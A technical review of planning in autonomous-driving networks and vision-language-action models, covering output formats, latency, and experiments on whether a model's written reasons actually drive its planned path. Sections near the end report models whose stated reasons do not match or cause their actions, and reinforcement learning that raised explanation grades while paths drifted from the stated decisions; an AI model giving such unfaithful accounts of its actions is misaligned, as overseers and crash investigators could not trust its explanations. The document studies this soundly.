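$$\lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^t).$$

UniAD's last step is a hand-written safety rule with two terms. The first keeps the final path $\tau$ close to the network's proposal. The second is a penalty $D$ that grows as the waypoint at time $t$ gets closer to cells in the predicted occupancy $\hat O^t$. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms.

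Queries can carry information that an object list leaves out, such as a sign that the pedestrian is hurrying, if that information helped in training. They also let training signals pass back from the planned path to the tracking module. The team found training more stable in two stages, with six passes over the data for tracking and mapping and then twenty for the whole network.

Hu, Yang and colleagues trained versions of the network without some of the tasks to find out which ones mattered. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took, and how often the planned path hit something in the recording.

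| Version | Distance from human path (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks, shared features but separate output heads | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Planner only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planner | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five tasks, connected by queries | 1.004 | 0.430 |

The version with separate heads did worst, even though it trained on all five tasks. Training on extra tasks helped the planner only when it could use the other modules' results. Otherwise, the extra training may have hurt the planner by pulling the shared features in different directions.

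Adding occupancy cut collisions by 40% but hardly changed the planned path's distance from the human path. The hand-written step probably accounts for some of that reduction. In a separate test of the planner's parts, that step reduced collisions at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% and increased the distance from the human path from 1.76 to 1.81 metres.

Prediction improved in a similar way. The motion module's error was 0.815 metres when trained alone, 0.736 with tracking and mapping, and 0.710 with occupancy as well. Adding the planner raised it slightly, to 0.728. Tracking and mapping barely changed, so joint training mostly helped the later stages. Hu, Yang and colleagues also describe a scene in which the tracker missed objects but the planned path remained reasonable, possibly because the planner reads the grid directly.

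These figures are better evidence about how the tasks affect one another than about safety. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's evaluation was only open-loop, and *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found that a network given only the car's own motion, and no images, matched leading planners on the same two measures. UniAD crashed frequently in the closed-loop NeuroNCAP simulation, a result that is more relevant to safety.

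### What came after UniAD

UniAD is now mainly of historical interest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, calls it a conceptual turning point and traces several lines of work from it. VAD represented lanes and objects as vectors instead of using dense grids, and VADv2 added probabilities over possible plans. ThinkTwice showed that a planning module with too little capacity can limit how well the whole system drives.

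*PARA-Drive* (2024), another successor, describes a network whose modules run in parallel instead of in a chain and jointly train a shared BEV grid. On nuScenes it reduced distance errors by up to 28.8% and collision rates by up to 43.3% compared with earlier work. This result is hard to reconcile with UniAD's table, in which a parallel design with separate heads came last. The most likely explanation is that the design of the heads and the training matter more than the order of the tasks, so UniAD's results are weak evidence for keeping perception, prediction and planning in sequence.

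*Divide and Merge* (2025) addresses conflicts between tasks more directly. It separates what the network learns about movement from what it learns about object identity, and applies this method to both UniAD and SparseDrive, a planner without a dense grid.

### Writing the path as text

A VLM already writes text, so the simplest way to get a path from it is to train it to write coordinates. Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small Google model. In one published example, the model writes 25 coordinate pairs, one for every 0.2 seconds of a five-second path. They begin "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" and end 31.83 metres ahead. The gaps between them grow as the car accelerates from about 4 to 8.5 metres per second.

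The main advantage is that the model needs no new parts and can use what it learned in pretraining. The network's average error on nuScenes was 0.32 metres when the Waymo team started training from Gemini's weights and 0.37 metres when they started from random weights. That is a modest gain on an easy test, since the image-free network scores 0.35. EMMA's lane descriptions are better evidence that pretraining helps. Its lanes were up to 10% more accurate when the coordinates were written with brackets and the word "and" between them than when they were written as a bare list of numbers. The team attributes this to Gemini's experience with similar text.

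Text also lets one model do several tasks. With a different prompt, EMMA lists the objects around the car or the lanes it could drive in, and training on these tasks together improved its performance on all of them. An engineer can compare the listed objects with the planned path, but Hwang and colleagues warn that the two are not guaranteed to agree.

The typical failure is imprecision. A language model writes a number in pieces, and Sun, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this makes waypoints less accurate. Wang, Yu and Tang (2025) list weak numerical reasoning among the common faults of driving VLAs in *CoT4AD*. Ordinary text training makes the problem worse because it does not measure errors in metres. If the correct coordinate is 20.92, both 20.93 and 26.92 have one wrong digit, but the first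 is off by a centimetre and the second by six metres. The text format also permits paths that no car could follow.

EMMA can reduce the risk of an odd answer by generating up to 24 paths and keeping the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This improved accuracy on Waymo's own data, with little further benefit beyond about 12 paths, but made no significant difference on nuScenes. Generating more paths takes more computation, and writing paths as text is already slow because the model must generate the pieces of each number one at a time.

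### Choosing movements from a codebook

Discrete action tokens shorten the answer. Developers typically cut recorded trajectories into short pieces, group similar pieces, and assign each group a token. The list of tokens and their movements is called a codebook. For example, one token might represent moving 4 metres straight ahead in half a second, and another moving 3.5 metres. Ten such tokens would cover five seconds, whereas EMMA's answer contains fifty numbers.

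Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed *AutoVLA* partly because earlier vision-language-action models often produced physically infeasible actions. *AutoVLA* converts continuous trajectories into discrete tokens, so one model can write its reasoning in words and then continue the same sequence with movements. If every movement in a codebook comes from a real car, each token is physically possible on its own, but two in a row can still be impossible, for example a sharp left followed immediately by a sharp right.

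Tokens introduce rounding errors. If the right movement in the example is 3.8 metres, the nearest token is 4 metres, which is 20 centimetres too far. Ten errors of this size in the same direction would add up to 2 metres, enough for the car to stop beyond a line instead of before it. A larger codebook has finer steps, but each token then appears less often in training.

New tokens also start with no meaning from pretraining, which is why Hwang and colleagues preferred text. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this with LinkVLA, a model that puts words and movements in a shared codebook and is trained to translate between them in both directions.

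### Refining noise into a path

In the third approach, a vision-language model (VLM) interprets the scene and a second network, the action expert, plans the path. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* this is a Planning Expert with about 1.1 billion parameters, attached to a VLM with 4 billion. The expert uses the keys and values that the VLM's attention layers store as they process images and text, rather than reading the VLM's words directly. These arrays contain much more detail than a sentence.

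The Planning Expert outputs 50 waypoints covering five seconds. Each has a distance ahead, a distance to the side and a heading, so a path is 150 numbers. The Qwen team divides the three values by 165 metres, 25 metres and 90 degrees to put them on similar scales. The expert generates all 150 numbers together by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible path.

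In training, the method takes a recorded path $\tau_1$ and a set of random numbers $\tau_0$, and mixes them:

$$\tau_t = (1-t)\,\tau_0 + t\,\tau_1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the real path. The network receives the mixture, along with the VLM's keys and values, and predicts the real path. This prediction, $\hat\tau_1$, is the predicted endpoint. It implies a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the numbers should change:

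$$v = \frac{\hat\tau_1 - \tau_t}{1-t}.$$

The numerator is the remaining distance to the endpoint, and the denominator is the remaining time. This "time" measures progress from noise to path, not seconds on the road.

The training loss compares this velocity with the true one, $\tau_1 - \tau_0$. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that the two velocities differ by $(\hat\tau_1 - \tau_1)/(1-t)$. The same endpoint error therefore adds more to the loss as $t$ approaches 1, and the Qwen team caps $t$ at 0.9 in training to keep the denominator at or above 0.1. Small extra penalties discourage jittery waypoints and abrupt changes in acceleration.

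To plan a path, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten Euler steps. Each step assumes that the velocity stays constant for a tenth of the time:

$$\tau_{t+0.1} = \tau_t + 0.1\,v.$$

Take just one of the 150 numbers, the distance ahead for one waypoint. Suppose that its random starting value is $-0.5$ and the network predicts an endpoint of 0.2. At $t=0$,

$$v = \frac{0.2-(-0.5)}{1-0} = 0.7, \qquad -0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = -0.43.$$

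At the second step, where $t=0.1$, the velocity is $0.63/0.9 = 0.7$ again if the prediction is still 0.2, and the value moves to $-0.36$. If the prediction stays the same, the value reaches 0.2 after ten steps. Multiplying by 165 metres gives a waypoint 33 metres ahead, about where a car travelling at 40 km/h would be after three seconds. The starting value of $-0.5$ corresponds to a point 82.5 metres behind the car.

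The prediction usually changes between steps. Suppose that after five steps the value is $-0.15$, and the network now predicts 0.1 because the other waypoints have begun to form a braking path. The velocity drops to $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and five more steps end at 0.1, or 16.5 metres. In the tenth step the remaining time equals the step size, so the value lands exactly on the network's last prediction. The earlier steps matter because they gradually improve the path from which the network makes that prediction.

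Flow matching avoids the digit errors that can occur when a path is written as text and the rounding errors that come from using a codebook. It also takes the same number of steps however many waypoints the path has. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, so if a car could safely pass an obstacle on either side, flow matching can produce either path. A network trained to output a single best guess might average the two and steer into the obstacle.

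Precision is still a concern, because an error of 0.01 in the scaled distance is 1.65 metres on the road. Freely placed waypoints also don't have to obey the laws of motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) handles this second problem differently from the Qwen team. Its VLM first generates a chain of reasoning and a rough path in discrete tokens, and an action expert then uses flow matching to produce a smooth path. This path consists of accelerations and curvatures at 64 time steps, and a simple model of vehicle motion calculates the positions from them, so the path cannot jump sideways.

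The more characteristic failure is that the two networks disagree. The VLM may write that the car should give way while the expert outputs a path that keeps going. Hu, Liu and colleagues list aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control as one of the field's unsolved problems. Alpamayo-R1 reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

A planner may also need fewer than ten steps. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes a model with a set of learned action queries, which read the VLM's internal state and produce the path in a single step. It reports that this is much faster than writing tokens one by one or refining noise. These output methods are hard to compare fairly because the published models mostly use different VLMs and different driving data.

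### A slow adviser and a fast planner

Dual-system designs run the VLM only occasionally and use its output to guide a smaller planner that runs continuously. In the dual version of DriveVLM (2024), the VLM supplies a coarse path that a conventional planner refines at a higher rate. In Senna (2024), the VLM outputs a short decision, such as slowing down while going straight, and a separate end-to-end planner converts it into waypoints. BIRDriver's VLM supplies a few key points to the planner PLUTO.

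These designs let the car react while the VLM is still working, and they let developers replace the VLM without rebuilding the planner. Sun and colleagues note that their planners are typically diffusion models, which refine noise much as flow matching does.

One weakness is that the VLM's advice can arrive late. Suppose the VLM takes one second to produce each piece of advice, and the pedestrian steps out just after the VLM receives its images. Advice based on images of the pedestrian will arrive almost two seconds later, because the VLM must finish its current answer and then write another. At 40 km/h the car travels about 22 metres in that time. The planner therefore has to detect the pedestrian by itself and brake even if the latest advice is to continue. If it can, the VLM is mainly useful for situations that develop slowly, such as a lane closure or a police officer waving traffic through.

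The advice also has to pass through a narrow interface, and it may be wrong. NVIDIA tested its own Alpamayo 2 Super on this sort of short decision, using 94,000 internal clips. The overlap between the model's decisions and the correct labels was 74.59% for steering and 73.55% for lanes, but only 61.91% for speeding up and slowing down, the decision that matters most for the pedestrian. NVIDIA suggests that a modular planner could use such outputs directly, but the planner would need a way to detect bad advice.

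### Fitting the model into the car

A planner that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each plan, including the time to process the images. If it misses the deadline, the car can keep following its previous trajectory, which usually extends several seconds ahead, but it will respond more slowly to anything new.

The output format greatly affects how long planning takes. If each of EMMA's 25 waypoints needed ten tokens and each token took 5 milliseconds, generating the path alone would take 1.25 seconds. Waymo built a faster version, with shorter paths and no written reasoning, among other changes, that produces three plans a second, compared with 1.8 for UniAD.

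Memory is limited too. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has about 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion in the model that interprets the scene and 2 billion in the action expert. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 68 gigabytes. According to the Qwen team, carmakers are also starting to run driving functions and cockpit functions such as voice assistants on the same computer, which leaves less capacity for each.

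Quantisation reduces memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same weights would need about 17 gigabytes, and the chip could read them faster. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so every parameter is rounded to the nearest one. This rounding may barely change the average score but weaken the model's response to something rare or faint, such as a half-hidden pedestrian. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests on the quantised model.

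It is also unclear how much the largest models gain from their size. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super with Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, a 10-billion-parameter predecessor, on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes. Each model proposed six paths, and only the one closest to the human driver's path was scored. The larger model's average error was half a centimetre lower, at 0.911 metres against 0.916. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, the larger model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the smaller one 1.37 ± 0.10 over 913 scenes. These ranges overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance.

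NVIDIA sees the large model partly as a teacher for distillation into smaller student networks. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work, using SimLingo, an earlier driving VLA, as the teacher. The student learns from recorded driving and also learns to match the teacher's visual features, internal queries, waypoints and word probabilities. The team trains the driving part first and then freezes it, so that learning to produce commentary can't make the driving worse.

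RT-VLA had a driving score of 85.19 on 220 simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo. The same student model scored 34.05 when trained without distillation from the teacher. RT-VLA takes 34 milliseconds per frame and SimLingo takes 1,544, which the paper reports as a 44.8-fold speed-up.

That comparison is misleading because SimLingo was writing text and RT-VLA was not. SimLingo-BASE, an existing version without language, takes 41 milliseconds and scores 85.94. RT-VLA is only about 19% faster than that and scores slightly lower. With language switched on in both models, RT-VLA takes 196 milliseconds and is 7.9 times as fast as SimLingo. For routine driving, though, most of the time saved comes from not writing anything. Huang and colleagues suggest generating explanations afterwards from logged images, but those explanations can't have influenced the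 driving.

In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model for use in the car. It combines a 2-billion-parameter backbone with a diffusion action expert and writes out its reasoning only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). It belongs to the same family as the larger Alpamayo 2 Super but has its own backbone, Cosmos 3 Edge, so its results don't show how well distillation preserves the larger model's abilities. NVIDIA reports in its page summary that the model takes 160–190 milliseconds to go from camera image to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's in-car computer.

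NVIDIA also reports that reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation improved the Edge model's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. A relative gain can't show how often the car still crashes, because that depends on the starting score.

The table shows how far a car travels at 40 km/h while it waits for a plan, based on the developers' own timings. The UniAD and EMMA times assume that the model finishes one plan before starting the next.

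| Model | Time per plan (ms) | Distance covered (m) | Source of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, with language | 1,544 | 17.2 | Carnegie Mellon |
| UniAD | 556 | 6.2 | Waymo |
| EMMA, faster version | 333 | 3.7 | Waymo |
| RT-VLA, with language | 196 | 2.2 | Carnegie Mellon |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 160–190 | 1.8–2.1 | NVIDIA |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 99 | 1.1 | NVIDIA |
| SimLingo-BASE, no language | 41 | 0.5 | Carnegie Mellon |
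| RT-VLA, no language | 34 | 0.4 | Carnegie Mellon |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Carnegie Mellon team timed RT-VLA on an A100, a data-centre chip that no production car uses, so the model would probably run slower on the road. NVIDIA measured Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds in a car.

Average planning times are also less useful for models that reason only when needed. Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time on an empty road by writing no reasoning, and presumably takes longer when the scene is complicated, which may be when the car has the least time to react. Developers of such models should report the slowest plans separately, along with what was happening on the road at the time.

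## Deciding whether language reasoning improves driving decisions

Written reasoning slows planning. In Alpamayo-R1, generating about 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan, and a car at 40 km/h travels about 0.8 metres in those 70 milliseconds. To be worth the delay, the reasoning has to improve the driving or give people a reliable account of it, and it could do either without the other.

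### What developers want from language

Developers mainly hope that pretraining will help with rare situations because, as *Qwen-Drive-1.0* argues, no finite set of driving data can cover everything a car will meet. Language would also let a passenger give instructions, such as "stop after the next junction". The reasons a model states could help engineers work out why a car braked, and *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that software could check those reasons while the car is driving.

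### How people and models write the reasons

A chain-of-causation trace is a short text that links a driving decision to whatever caused it. In NVIDIA's reference trace for one all-way stop, the ego vehicle slows and waits at the sign to yield to a black SUV from the left and a white car from the right, both going straight across, and will then proceed. Every detail is relevant to the decision. NVIDIA contrasts this with a trace from an older dataset. A model would learn little about when to brake from the older trace, which mentions the sunshine and the absence of traffic lights and pedestrians, then recommends keeping a safe distance.

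NVIDIA's annotators start from a keyframe, usually half a second before the driver starts to react. They first watch only the two seconds before it and list anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian's position. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from closed lists. For the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, the speed decision would be to yield. Finally, they write a trace that links the decision to items on their list. This order stops them from citing a pedestrian who was not yet visible at the keyframe.

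A second annotator checks each trace, and auditors re-examine 10–20% of them. The rules favour immediate causes, so a car third in a queue is labelled as waiting for the car in front, not for the red light. However, people verify only about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 write most of the traces for the 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade traces with true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

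The Qwen team automated the whole process. A rule-based program identifies the manoeuvre from the recorded path, and a large model writes a trace for it. Other models then check that the trace matches the path, classify the role of each cause and reject traces that reveal the future.

In both methods, whoever writes the trace starts from the driver's action and looks for a cause that fits. Audits can't remove this weakness. If the driver slowed because they had nearly missed their turning, the trace may still give a pedestrian on the pavement as the reason. A model trained on such traces learns to write plausible explanations of human driving, which may differ from the real ones.

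### Measuring decisions

Decision accuracy is the share of scenes in which a model chooses the manoeuvre labelled as correct. It is a coarse measure because a model that decides to slow down for a pedestrian is scored as correct even if its planned path has the car braking two metres too late.

Multiple-choice tests, such as VLADBench, which covers a hierarchy of driving skills, are the easiest to mark. Qwen-Drive-1.0 scored 66.52% on VLADBench, only about one percentage point above the general-purpose model it was built from (65.38%). Multiple-choice questions can also give away part of the answer. For example, a model asked whether to slow for the pedestrian can infer from the question that there is a pedestrian.

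In other tests, the model must choose a manoeuvre, and in the strictest it must also identify the right cause. The Qwen team built one of these stricter tests from NVIDIA's public recordings. Each model being tested writes a reasoning trace, and another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, extracts the key object and the decision so they can be marked.

| Model | Key object correct (%) | Decision correct (%) | Both correct (%) |
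|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 65.33 | 55.59 | 41.26 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 18.34 | 15.47 | 5.73 |
| Gemma4-12B | 12.89 | 10.32 | 4.01 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 9.46 | 8.31 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the starting model | 8.88 | 9.17 | 2.58 |

The percentages fit a test of 349 scenes, so Qwen-Drive-1.0 got about 144 fully right and its nearest rival about 20. That lead is too large to be chance, but the set-up explains some of it. The Qwen team designed the test, and a Qwen model judged the answers. Qwen-Drive-1.0 had also trained on traces in the same style, written by another Qwen model for the same collection of recordings. Alpamayo-1.5 had trained on chain-of-causation traces too, but with different prompts and inputs, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns against treating Alpamayo-1.5's 3.44% as evidence of weak causal reasoning.

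The rivals' scores are suspiciously low. Gemma4-12B made the right decision in only 10% of these scenes but scored 61% on the Qwen team's separate test of decisions in Chinese cities, where Qwen-Drive-1.0 scored 71%. That test may be easier, but its ten-point lead still seems a more believable estimate of the difference in ability than the sevenfold lead here.

Even Qwen-Drive-1.0 gave the wrong cause for about a quarter of its correct decisions. Better causal answers also barely improved its driving. The Qwen team trained the same planner on two versions of the VLM, one from before the language training and one from after. The share of scenes where the VLM got both the decision and its cause right rose from 2.58% to 40.97%, but the planner's score on difficult Waymo recordings, based on human ratings of possible paths, rose only from 7.88 to 7.91 out of 10.

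### Comparing models with and without reasoning

The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA trained versions of the model on the same clips to produce no text, a short action label such as "gentle decelerate", or a full reasoning trace before the path. NVIDIA again scored only the best of six proposed paths. On difficult scenes, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.994 metres with no text to 0.928 with action labels and 0.868 with full traces.

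About half of that improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvre, without giving any reason for it. For a larger version on more ordinary scenes, action labels alone cut the error from 0.976 to 0.927 metres, which was most of the full drop to 0.908. In one test of the small version, however, the labels alone made the error slightly larger.

NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% ± 2 of them, compared with 17% ± 3 without. This closed-loop result is more persuasive than the distance errors. The reported 25% reduction in close encounters is much weaker evidence, because the rate fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario, with error margins of two to three points.

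*Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports smaller effects. Giving the same trained planner a written reason raised its NAVSIM score from 87.8 to 88.2 and its score on Waymo's test recordings from 7.76 to 7.78. Only a quarter of the planner's training examples included a reason, which may have limited the benefit.

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NoRD*, set out to show that a driving VLA could do without reasoning traces. Their 3-billion-parameter model goes straight from images and recent motion to movement tokens. After imitating 80,000 NAVSIM examples, it scored only 76.66, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised this to just 77.18. The team attributed the small gain to the algorithm rather than the missing reasoning. They found that the algorithm gave too little weight to scenes in which the model's attempts varied widely, such as sharp turns. An existing variant without this bias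 raised the score to 85.62.

AutoVLA, which does write out its reasons, scored 89.1 on the same test, 3.5 points more than NoRD. But it was trained on more than 212,000 examples and takes in twelve images to NoRD's three, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to reasoning. NoRD also reports a narrow win over AutoVLA, 92.4 to 92.1, when each model makes six attempts. That result relies on the benchmark's own score to pick the best attempt, which a car on the road can't do.

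| Comparison | Parameters | Training data | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.5 billion | Same clips | Difficult recordings, error in metres | 0.994 | 0.868 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3 billion | Same clips | Ordinary recordings, error in metres | 0.976 | 0.908 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 5 billion | Same model | NAVSIM, out of 100 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| NoRD and AutoVLA | 3 billion (NoRD) | AutoVLA had over 2.5 times as much | NAVSIM, out of 100 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
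| NoRD and AutoVLA | 3 billion (NoRD) | Different | Waymo recordings, out of 10 | 7.71 | 7.56 |
| NoRD and Poutine | 3 billion (NoRD) | Poutine had 17 times as much | Waymo recordings, out of 10 | 7.71 | 7.99 |

Like-for-like comparisons favour reasoning, but the gain ranges from substantial on NVIDIA's difficult scenes to almost nothing on NAVSIM. NoRD shows that a model can score respectably without reasoning, and a small policy with no language has beaten Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Neither result proves that reasoning is useless, and Rawal and colleagues do not claim that it is. A later summary, *NoRD* (Gupta and Rawal, 2026), lists aggressive manoeuvres, overcautious stops and blindness to traffic behind among the model's failures. The blindness is probably due to NoRD's lack of a rear camera rather than its lack of language.

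A more informative experiment would be to train NoRD with and without traces, keeping the data, cameras and algorithm the same. NVIDIA's comparison comes close to this, but it doesn't show whether the written reason helps while the car is driving or whether learning to write reasons gave the network better internal features. In the second case, developers could use traces in training and save the 70 milliseconds on the road by not generating them.

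### When the words and the path disagree

A model can correctly identify a red light and still plan to accelerate. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, use this example to argue that correct answers about a scene are no evidence that language affects the driving. They trace part of the problem to the training data. If someone writes the instruction "turn left" after an expert driver has turned left, the images may already make the turn predictable, so the model can fit the data while ignoring the instruction.

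Action Dreaming starts from a single moment in the CARLA driving simulator and calculates several futures for the car, such as speeding up, changing lane or heading for a traffic cone. Each future has its own instruction, but the image is always the same, so the model has to use the words to produce the right path. The paths are never driven, so researchers can safely test an instruction to hit something. A flag in the prompt sets whether the model should follow every instruction or refuse unsafe ones. The model was trained on one simulated town and tested on another.

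Action Dreaming can show that external instructions affect the path, but it doesn't test whether the model's own reasons do. The training also brought no clear benefit for ordinary driving, since the version of SimLingo without language scored slightly higher on Bench2Drive.

LinkVLA, the model in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, relies instead on its shared codebook of words and movements. Each movement token stands for a cell of the ground around the car. Before dividing the ground into cells, the model compresses each coordinate $z$:

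$$z' = \text{sign}(z)\,\log(1 + k|z|),$$

where $k$ controls how strong the compression is. With $k = 1$, a cell 30 metres away is about 15 times as long as one a metre away, so the path is most precise where the car will be next. In training, cells next to the correct one earn partial credit, which means that a near miss costs less than a wild error. LinkVLA's developers report better instruction following and better driving, although the shared codebook and two-way training only make it easier for the network to connect words with movements. They don't force the path to depend on the words.

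Rewarding good explanations can make the mismatch worse. NVIDIA first applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo-R1's reasoning alone, with another model grading each trace against a reference. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched the stated decision fell from 62% to 53%, and the average path error grew from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. Close encounters fell, though, from 6.9% to 5.8%. When NVIDIA added a reward for matching the path to the reasoning, the share of matching paths rose to 85% and the error fell to 1.92 metres.

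VLMs can also answer questions about a driving scene without using the images. *DriveBench* (2025), by Xie, Kong and colleagues, tested VLMs with corrupted images or none at all and found that they often still gave plausible answers, apparently from general knowledge and cues in the question. A fluent description of a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the model detected one.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

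Several groups tested this link directly in 2026. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons that four driving VLAs had written and had each model plan again from the same images. Any change of wording might nudge the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

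$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d_T$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after edit $T$. If reversing "slow for the pedestrian" moves the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres. For scale, the team also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

The table shows the results in metres on NVIDIA's recordings. "Rewritten" means a language model changed the decision, "negated" means a fixed template reversed it, and "swapped" means the decision came from another scene.

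| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision swapped | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on a different dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in the text's meaning, with an effect up to 19% as large as that of the camera input. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and the Alpamayo-R1 version in this test was not, so the difference between them fits NVIDIA's claim that such training strengthens the link between text and path.

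Manalu and colleagues describe the link as weak overall. That may slightly understate it for Alpamayo-1.5, because blanking every camera is an extreme comparison and a shift of 0.6 metres can matter in a narrow street. A weak response is sometimes desirable. If "slow for the pedestrian" is replaced with "the road is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, a safe model should brake anyway. But the text is less useful as an explanation when the model's driving doesn't depend on it.

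The team then used image-editing software to erase the object that each model had named. The models' new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but their planned paths didn't always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but planned almost the same path.

In a simpler check, the team compared stated directions with where the unedited paths ended. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, close to the half expected by chance. The check is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models because their traces often describe a brief nudge around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. The endpoint may therefore reveal little about the manoeuvre.

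AutoVLA's written reasoning usually agrees with the path it plans, but editing the reasoning hardly changes the path, probably because both depend on the same images and route command. Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore not enough to show that the reason caused the action.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which the scene may influence the action only through the written reasoning. Most current driving VLAs would fail it because their planners also receive the image features. This extra input is probably useful, since the planner needs to know a pedestrian's position to the nearest ten centimetres and a sentence can't record it that precisely.

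Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) changed the premise instead of the reason in *CausalDriveBench*. They asked, for example, whether the car would still have gone ahead if the green light had been red, and had driving models plan a path for the altered scene. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Many of the planned paths either changed too much or stayed close to the original. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no significant correlation with accuracy on the paths. With so few models, only a correlation above roughly 0.6 would have been significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate link.

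### Checking whether stated reasons affect actions

These experiments suggest a procedure that a developer or assessor could use before relying on a model's reasons.

1. Collect scenes in which the reason ought to matter, including plenty of braking for people, and save the model's own reasons and paths. Feed each reason back in unchanged with the same random seed. If the path moves, fix the test equipment before going further.
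2. Paraphrase each reason several times and measure how far the path moves. This is the noise level.
3. Reverse the decision, then change only the cause, then delete the text. Check whether the path moves by more than the noise level and in the direction of the new text, and measure changes in speed as well as position. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a blunter version, which replaces every reason with the same instruction to turn right and leaves all other inputs alone.
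4. Erase the pedestrian from the images. In a separate run, erase something irrelevant of a similar size, such as a distant parked car. The reason and the braking should both change in the first run and stay the same in the second.
5. On unedited scenes, compare the stated decision with the whole path, so that the check includes braking and temporary nudges.
6. Turn the reasoning off and let the model drive in simulation, counting collisions and departures from the road with and without it.

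If the stated decisions match the car's paths but editing them doesn't change those paths, the stated reasons don't affect the driving, and crash investigators shouldn't treat them as causes. Text that has too much influence is more dangerous. If a false "the road is clear" makes the car drive on towards a visible pedestrian, a single hallucinated sentence could cause a crash.

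## Training the model on human driving and by trial and error

Most models first learn to drive through imitation learning, which trains them to copy the paths that human drivers took. Recordings of human driving are plentiful and the method is stable, but it fails in predictable ways. Much recent work tries to prevent these failures, either by hiding misleading inputs or by letting the model learn from its own attempts.

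### Why copying goes wrong

Small errors can take the car into situations that the data don't cover. Suppose the model steers a little too far to the right and the car ends up 20 centimetres from the kerb. The recordings contain few examples of steering back from there, so the next plan is likely to be worse. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) adds that each recorded scene has only one outcome, even where several actions would have been safe.

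A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes ten plans a second, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. In one minute it makes 600 plans, so if the errors are independent, the average number of bad plans is 0.06. But if the first error puts the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later plan is bad too, the average is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0001 \times 600^2 = 18,$$

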